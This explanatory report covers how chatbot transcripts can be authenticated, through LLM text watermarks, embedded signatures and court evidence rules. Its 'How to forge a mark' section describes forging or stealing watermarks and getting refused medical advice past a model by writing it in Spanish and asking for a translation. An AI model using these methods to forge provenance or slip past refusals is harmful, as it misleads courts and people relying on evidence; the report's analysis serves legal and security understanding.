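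*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's test results. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Mistral reports that its detector finds 91–95% of marked 256-token answers while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of unmarked ones. That is a much better result, but Mistral ran the comparison itself and used different texts.

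Without the key, outsiders can only look for a watermark's side effects. Desyatirikov gave Claude models a long number to copy after a phrase such as "I ate" and asked them to add one of four fruits. Under SynthID-Text with fixed keys, the last digits should bias the choice of fruit the same way across many sentences. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said it watermarked, the share of the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the final digit. On Sonnet 5, which was not watermarked at the time, it varied by 12 points. By November Anthropic had watermarked Sonnet 5 too, and the same test showed a 47-point variation, in a pattern much like Fable's.

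That before-and-after change is good evidence of a watermark, but other results in the audit complicate it. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed after Anthropic marked it, and an unmarked model from another company varied by 59 points. Fable refused some numbers more often than others, so its result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. Even a clear result would show only that a model marks its text, not whether a particular transcript carries the mark.

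### What a positive or negative test means

A positive watermark test suggests that a model using that key wrote much of the text. It doesn't identify the user, the question, the conversation or the day. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, since people also use Claude to translate or summarise other people's writing.

A provider could give each customer a different watermark key, then find the source of a text by checking which key fits. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could tell such a system from one with a shared key. Anthropic says its mark can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. That protects the woman's privacy, but it also means a detected mark can't show that the answer went to her.

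A watermark can occasionally expose a false date. Her transcript is dated 3 March 2026, but Anthropic didn't begin marking text until August. If the chatbot was Claude and the detector found a strong mark, the text must have passed through Claude months after the supposed conversation. She might have an innocent explanation, such as a later translation, but she would need to give it.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. In OpenAI's figures for 200 tokens, the detector flags 80% of marked passages and 1% of unmarked ones. A positive result is therefore 80 times as likely for marked text as for unmarked text. A negative result is only about five times as likely for unmarked text as for marked text, because the detector misses 20% of marked passages. In OpenAI's test with a quarter of the words changed, the detector flagged only 17% of marked passages. A negative result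 is then only 1.2 times as likely for unmarked text, which is almost no evidence.

If a provider tested her transcript and found no watermark, that would not prove the transcript was fake. She might have paraphrased the answer from memory, or received it before the provider began watermarking. Someone else might have run it through a tool that promises to remove watermarks. One such tool on the software-sharing site GitHub collected more than ten thousand endorsements within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

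### How to forge a mark

The easiest way to get a watermark on a false transcript is to have the real chatbot write it. A forger could ask for a short story in which a medical chatbot tells a patient to stop her blood thinner, then copy only the chatbot's lines. If the model refused, the forger could write the advice in Spanish and ask for an English translation. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the mark, because the model chooses every word. Asking the model to repeat a sentence exactly would work much less well, because it then has almost no choice of words.

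A forger can also start from a genuine answer. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" attacks, in which someone changes a few words of marked text or inserts hate speech. Suppose the provider's 200-token answer had 90 green tokens and the woman changed "keep" to "stop". Under the basic scheme, this can alter the colour of only two tokens, the new word and the one after it. At worst, 88 green tokens remain and z falls from 6.5 to 6.2, so the detector would still find the watermark in the forged answer.

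Other attacks imitate the watermark's pattern, which lets the forger write any text. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev studied them in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). The attacker collects many answers from the watermarked model and notes which words follow which others unusually often. Those words are probably on the green list. A second model, without a watermark, can then write the forged text while favouring them. *MarkSec* (2026), a comparison of attacks, treats most forgery of this type as a second step after stealing the pattern, and warns that a detector may accept the result as authentic.

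Newer attacks need less material and work on more schemes:

- *DITTO* (2025) trains a model on marked text until it reproduces the pattern. It reports highly effective forgeries against SynthID-Text as well as the green-list scheme.
- *RLSpoofer* (2026) used 100 pairs of training texts and a small model, with four billion parameters. Its forgeries against a scheme called PF-Watermark succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 6.0% for an earlier method that had 10,000 examples.

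Few people in a dispute over a chat would go to this trouble to remove a watermark when they could translate the text instead. The attacks still weaken honest users' evidence, because a provider can now claim that somebody forged the watermark in a transcript.

A public detector would make checking easier, but forgers could use it to test drafts until one passed. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes that the provider split the watermark across two keys and publish one. Anyone can run a first test with the public key. If a forger imitates only the public half, the provider can find the mismatch with the private key. The design doesn't rule out forgery, and the provider runs the decisive test even when it is a party to the dispute.

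### Hiding a signature in the words

Cryptographers have tried to replace these statistical arguments with stronger guarantees. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a mark that no practical test can find without the key, however many answers the tester collects. The software waits until the model has written a stretch of text that nobody could have predicted, then uses that stretch and the key to fix the randomness for what follows. An attacker without the key can't learn the pattern to copy it, because it can't be told apart from chance. But translating the text still removes the mark, and anyone who holds the key can forge the mark as well as detect it.

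A digital signature separates these two powers, since the public key can check but not sign. Fairoze and colleagues therefore proposed hiding a signature in the text itself. In outline, the process goes like this:

1. The model writes an opening passage normally.
2. The provider signs that passage with its secret key.
3. The model continues, and the software hides the signature in the new text one bit at a time. It hashes each short phrase, and if the hash starts with the wrong bit, the model writes the phrase again.
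4. Anyone with the public key can read the bits back and check them against the opening passage.

The newspaper could do the last step itself, without asking the provider, but an ordinary answer about warfarin would be far too short to hold the signature. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If each bit takes a phrase of four tokens, the signature needs 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, not counting the opening passage. The software would also need two attempts per phrase on average. It could halve the length by hiding two bits in each phrase, but each phrase would then take four attempts on average, and every further bit would double that number.

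*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) notes that any change to the signed passage invalidates an ordinary signature, and that the design by Fairoze and colleagues has the same limit. If the woman retyped the opening and dropped a comma, the check would fail. The paper suggests using "robust" signatures, which still verify after mild changes, and conjectures that they can be built. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), which appeared two months later, embeds such a signature in the text.

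In a robust scheme, "unforgeable" means only that nobody without the secret key can produce a text that passes unless it closely resembles one the provider signed. Suppose the rule allows changes to 2% of the tokens. In a 300-token answer that is six tokens, enough to forgive several typing errors, but changing "keep taking" to "stop taking" needs only one. Setting the allowance to zero would catch that change, but a changed comma would then make the text fail too. Any rule that counts changes has this conflict, because the number of altered words doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed.

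Some researchers try to measure meaning instead. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* summarises work by An and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to respond strongly to edits that distort the meaning and ignore those that preserve it, then tied the watermark to the model's output. This watermark might well break if an edit changed "keep" to "stop". A change in dose from 5 mg to 7.5 mg could be harder to catch, and there is no mathematical guarantee that a trained model will detect a change in meaning.

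To prove the exact wording of an answer, a provider would do better to send an ordinary signature with it than to rely on a watermark. The signature is only 64 bytes and works even for a one-line answer, but it can't help someone who kept only a screenshot.

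## How courts authenticate chat records

American courts admit conversations with chatbots as evidence, mostly without cryptography. Usually a witness testifies to what the record is, or the company that stores the chats produces its copy. A cryptographic signature might make a transcript more convincing, but a lawyer seldom needs one to get the transcript admitted.

### The federal rules

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to believe that it is genuine. Once the item is admitted, the jury hears both sides and decides. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, calls the Rule 901(a) standard low in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

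The woman with the blood thinner could meet the standard by testifying that she had this conversation on 3 March and saved it that evening. The provider could still cross-examine her and offer evidence that the chat never took place. The rules give her several other routes:

| Rule | What the court needs | Who could supply it in her case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 901(b)(1) | Testimony from someone who knows what the item is | The woman |
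| 901(b)(4) | Distinctive contents or appearance | The transcript, if it has details that only she would have typed |
| 901(b)(9) | A description of a system, with evidence that it produces accurate results | An engineer who knows how the provider stores chats |
| 902(13) | A certificate covering the same points | The same engineer, without coming to court |
| 902(14) | A certificate that a copy matches its original | The examiner who copied her phone |

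Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) date from 2017. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* reproduces Rule 902(13), which covers records generated by an electronic system. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* explains that a qualified person can certify that the copy before the court has the same hash as the original data.

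The hash therefore connects the copy in court to the woman's phone, but not to the chatbot. The hashes can also differ without any tampering. Above the Law's *Who's Amending the Federal Rules Anyway* (2018) pointed out that most parties hand over converted files instead of the originals, and a converted file has a different hash. This would happen if the provider stored the chat in a database and produced it as a PDF. The article also said that authentication had not been a huge obstacle to admitting documents.

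Lawyers also make little use of Rule 901(b)(9), according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*. It examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. Most concerned evidence from phones, computers and similar devices, including emails and screenshots. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two cases, while 13 opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. The courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12 cases. The sample is only a rough guide because none of the 19 opinions concerned a chatbot's answers and many rulings on evidence never appear in a written opinion.

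In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, with a certificate to authenticate them. The judge refused to admit all the spreadsheets in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information.

The essay also found that courts had confused whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate. The woman's lawyers would need to show that the provider's system stores answers correctly, not that the answers are medically sound. A judge who mixed up the two could ask her to prove that the chatbot is reliable, when her complaint is that it isn't.

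### Proposed rules on AI evidence

Two proposals could change these rules, but neither was close to taking effect in late 2026. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and that output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain the system.

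The committee published a first version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received mixed comments. It rewrote the rule in May 2026 but held back the new version so that technology experts could examine it. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the rule can't take effect before December 2029.

The rule probably wouldn't cover the woman's transcript, because she would offer the answer to show that she received it, not to show that stopping the drug was sensible. It could cover some tests the parties might run on the transcript. The draft defines AI broadly enough to include many programs that make predictions, so a provider that wanted to show the jury a negative result from its watermark detector might have to call an expert. Under the committee's draft note, the judge would also consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system, which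 would count against a detector that only the provider can run.

The other proposal, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected fakes. The working draft has two steps:

1. The party challenging an item must present enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI.
2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

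The second step is much stricter than the ordinary standard. Furman explains that testimony from a witness with knowledge would not usually be enough, because a good fake may have fooled the witness. The woman would almost certainly know whether she had forged her own transcript, but she would be asking for damages, so a judge might want more evidence than her word.

The law professor Daniel Capra, who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested facts that could support a challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists them, including missing metadata, no original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and known use of generative AI by the party offering it. A text file with a typed date might raise suspicion on the first two grounds. The last would mean nothing in her case, since anyone with a genuine chatbot transcript has used generative AI.

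The draft also fits forged transcripts poorly because it covers only fabrication by generative AI. If the woman had typed a false conversation by hand, the stricter test wouldn't apply. To invoke it, the provider would need evidence that another AI wrote the words she attributes to the provider's AI.

In May 2026 the committee decided that no amendment on deepfakes was needed for now. It had considered a survey in which only 15 of the 931 judges who responded reported a deepfake challenge. According to Brinsa, the question concerned photographs, video and audio, so a judge who had seen a dispute over a typed transcript had no reason to mention it. The survey also could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and nothing in the public record suggests that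 a forensic examination exposed the fake.

The committee returned to the subject on 15 October with a panel of experts. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the committee she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The draft rule remained unapproved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

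### What the parties disputed

In several well-known cases, the parties argued about issues other than authenticity. *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, concerned privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of evidence. Federal agents had seized documents that the defendant made with Claude while preparing his defence. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that they weren't privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy gave users no reason to expect secrecy. The defendant had in effect accepted that the documents were genuine by claiming them as his own confidential work.

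In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, prosecutors accused a man of starting what became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) reports that officials cited his ChatGPT history, including a question about who is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. The question appeared in an agent's affidavit supporting the charge. Apart from the rules on privilege, the rules of evidence don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant, so prosecutors could cite the chats without authenticating them.

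At a criminal trial, the harder question may be who typed the messages. A provider's log, like a signed email, identifies an account, which someone else may have used. The contents of the messages can help identify the writer. Malkin describes a vandalism investigation in which messages to ChatGPT mentioned smashing car windscreens and getting away with it the year before. The more such details match what the suspect did, the less likely it is that someone else wrote them. The provider has little reason to falsify the log in a case like this, because it isn't accused of anything.

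Two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides challenged the conduct of chatbot providers. The families in *Raine v. OpenAI*, in a California state court, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida, used long conversations to show how a chatbot had treated their sons over months. In Garcia, the parties first disputed whether a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. They agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered the chats.

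Federal Rule 106 offers a remedy for selective quotation, which OpenAI complained of in the Raine case, and California has a similar rule. If one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the court to admit any other part that in fairness should be considered with it. If the woman showed the jury only the advice to stop the drug, the provider could introduce the turn about her surgeon, as long as someone had kept a record of it.

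A provider's silence about authenticity early in a case is little evidence that it accepts the chat records as genuine. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a suit as legally insufficient, the court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made such a request in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A company can make these arguments first and dispute the authenticity of the chats later.

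In the copyright suits against OpenAI, a judge first ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Removing a name changes the text, so the hash of a cleaned conversation won't match the hash of the stored original. The plaintiffs therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it chose and cleaned the sample, though they can question its staff.

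Older cases about messages and videos suggest how a judge would respond if a provider simply called a transcript fake. Furman cites two:

- In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. An appeals court agreed that the trial judge should exclude the demonstration, because the defence had made no effort to connect it to the messages in the case.
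- In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court reversed the judgment for the defendant.

A provider would therefore need evidence about the woman's own transcript. The provider could show that its logs contain no such chat, or that the model named at the top didn't exist on 3 March.

### When the provider holds the records

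The provider usually has the fullest copy of a conversation, but it also decides how long to keep it, and it might be the company the woman is suing. In 2025, OpenAI's normal practice was to erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. If the woman's provider did the same and she deleted her chat on 4 March, it could be gone by early April, two weeks after her stroke.

American law partly makes up for this. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, so her lawyer would write to the provider immediately, giving the account and the date. If the provider then lost the chat through carelessness, and nothing could replace it, a federal judge could order steps to repair the harm. If the provider destroyed the chat to keep it from her, the judge could instruct the jury to presume that the chat would have hurt the provider's case. The woman has the same duty,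 so she shouldn't wipe her phone.

Courts can order much broader preservation. In the copyright suits, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 "to preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in Malkin). The order covered chats that people outside the suits had asked OpenAI to erase. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new data ended that September.

If the provider is the defendant, the woman can demand the chat during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material. If she is suing a health app instead, she can subpoena the company whose model the app used. She can also formally ask the provider to admit that its service sent these words. The provider must make a reasonable inquiry before it answers, and if it wrongly denies the request, it may have to pay what she spent proving the point, a penalty that doesn't apply to a false denial in a blog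 post.

If the provider's copy of a chat contains the advice a user says she received, its origin is hard to dispute, since courts often treat documents from a party's own files as authentic when the opponent offers them. If the copy is missing or contains a different answer, she needs evidence that the provider doesn't control. A forensic examiner could search her phone and laptop for the page's address in the browser history, saved fragments of the page, and screenshots with their creation times. A forger would have to make all of these consistent. The address of a chat page often contains an identifier for the conversation, and her lawyer could ask the provider's engineers whether their system issued it.

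The engineers would answer under oath. The lawyer could also ask them who can edit the logs, what the system prompt was on 3 March, and whether a filter could have replaced the answer after she saw it. An engineer who lied would risk prosecution, and employees might contradict one another.

All this takes money and usually a lawsuit. The people who argued over screenshots of Google's AI Overviews in 2024 could not subpoena Google. Even in court, the woman would depend on the provider's logs for much of the context, unless an outsider had recorded it or both sides had signed it during the chat.

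In Canada, Ontario's Evidence Act deals with part of this imbalance. When a party offers a record from its opponent's system, the court presumes that the system is sound unless there is evidence to the contrary. A patient in Toronto could therefore use the provider's log against it without first proving that the system worked. The presumption wouldn't help her if the log contained a safe answer. Ontario is also preparing rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on 3 November that the text was due that month.
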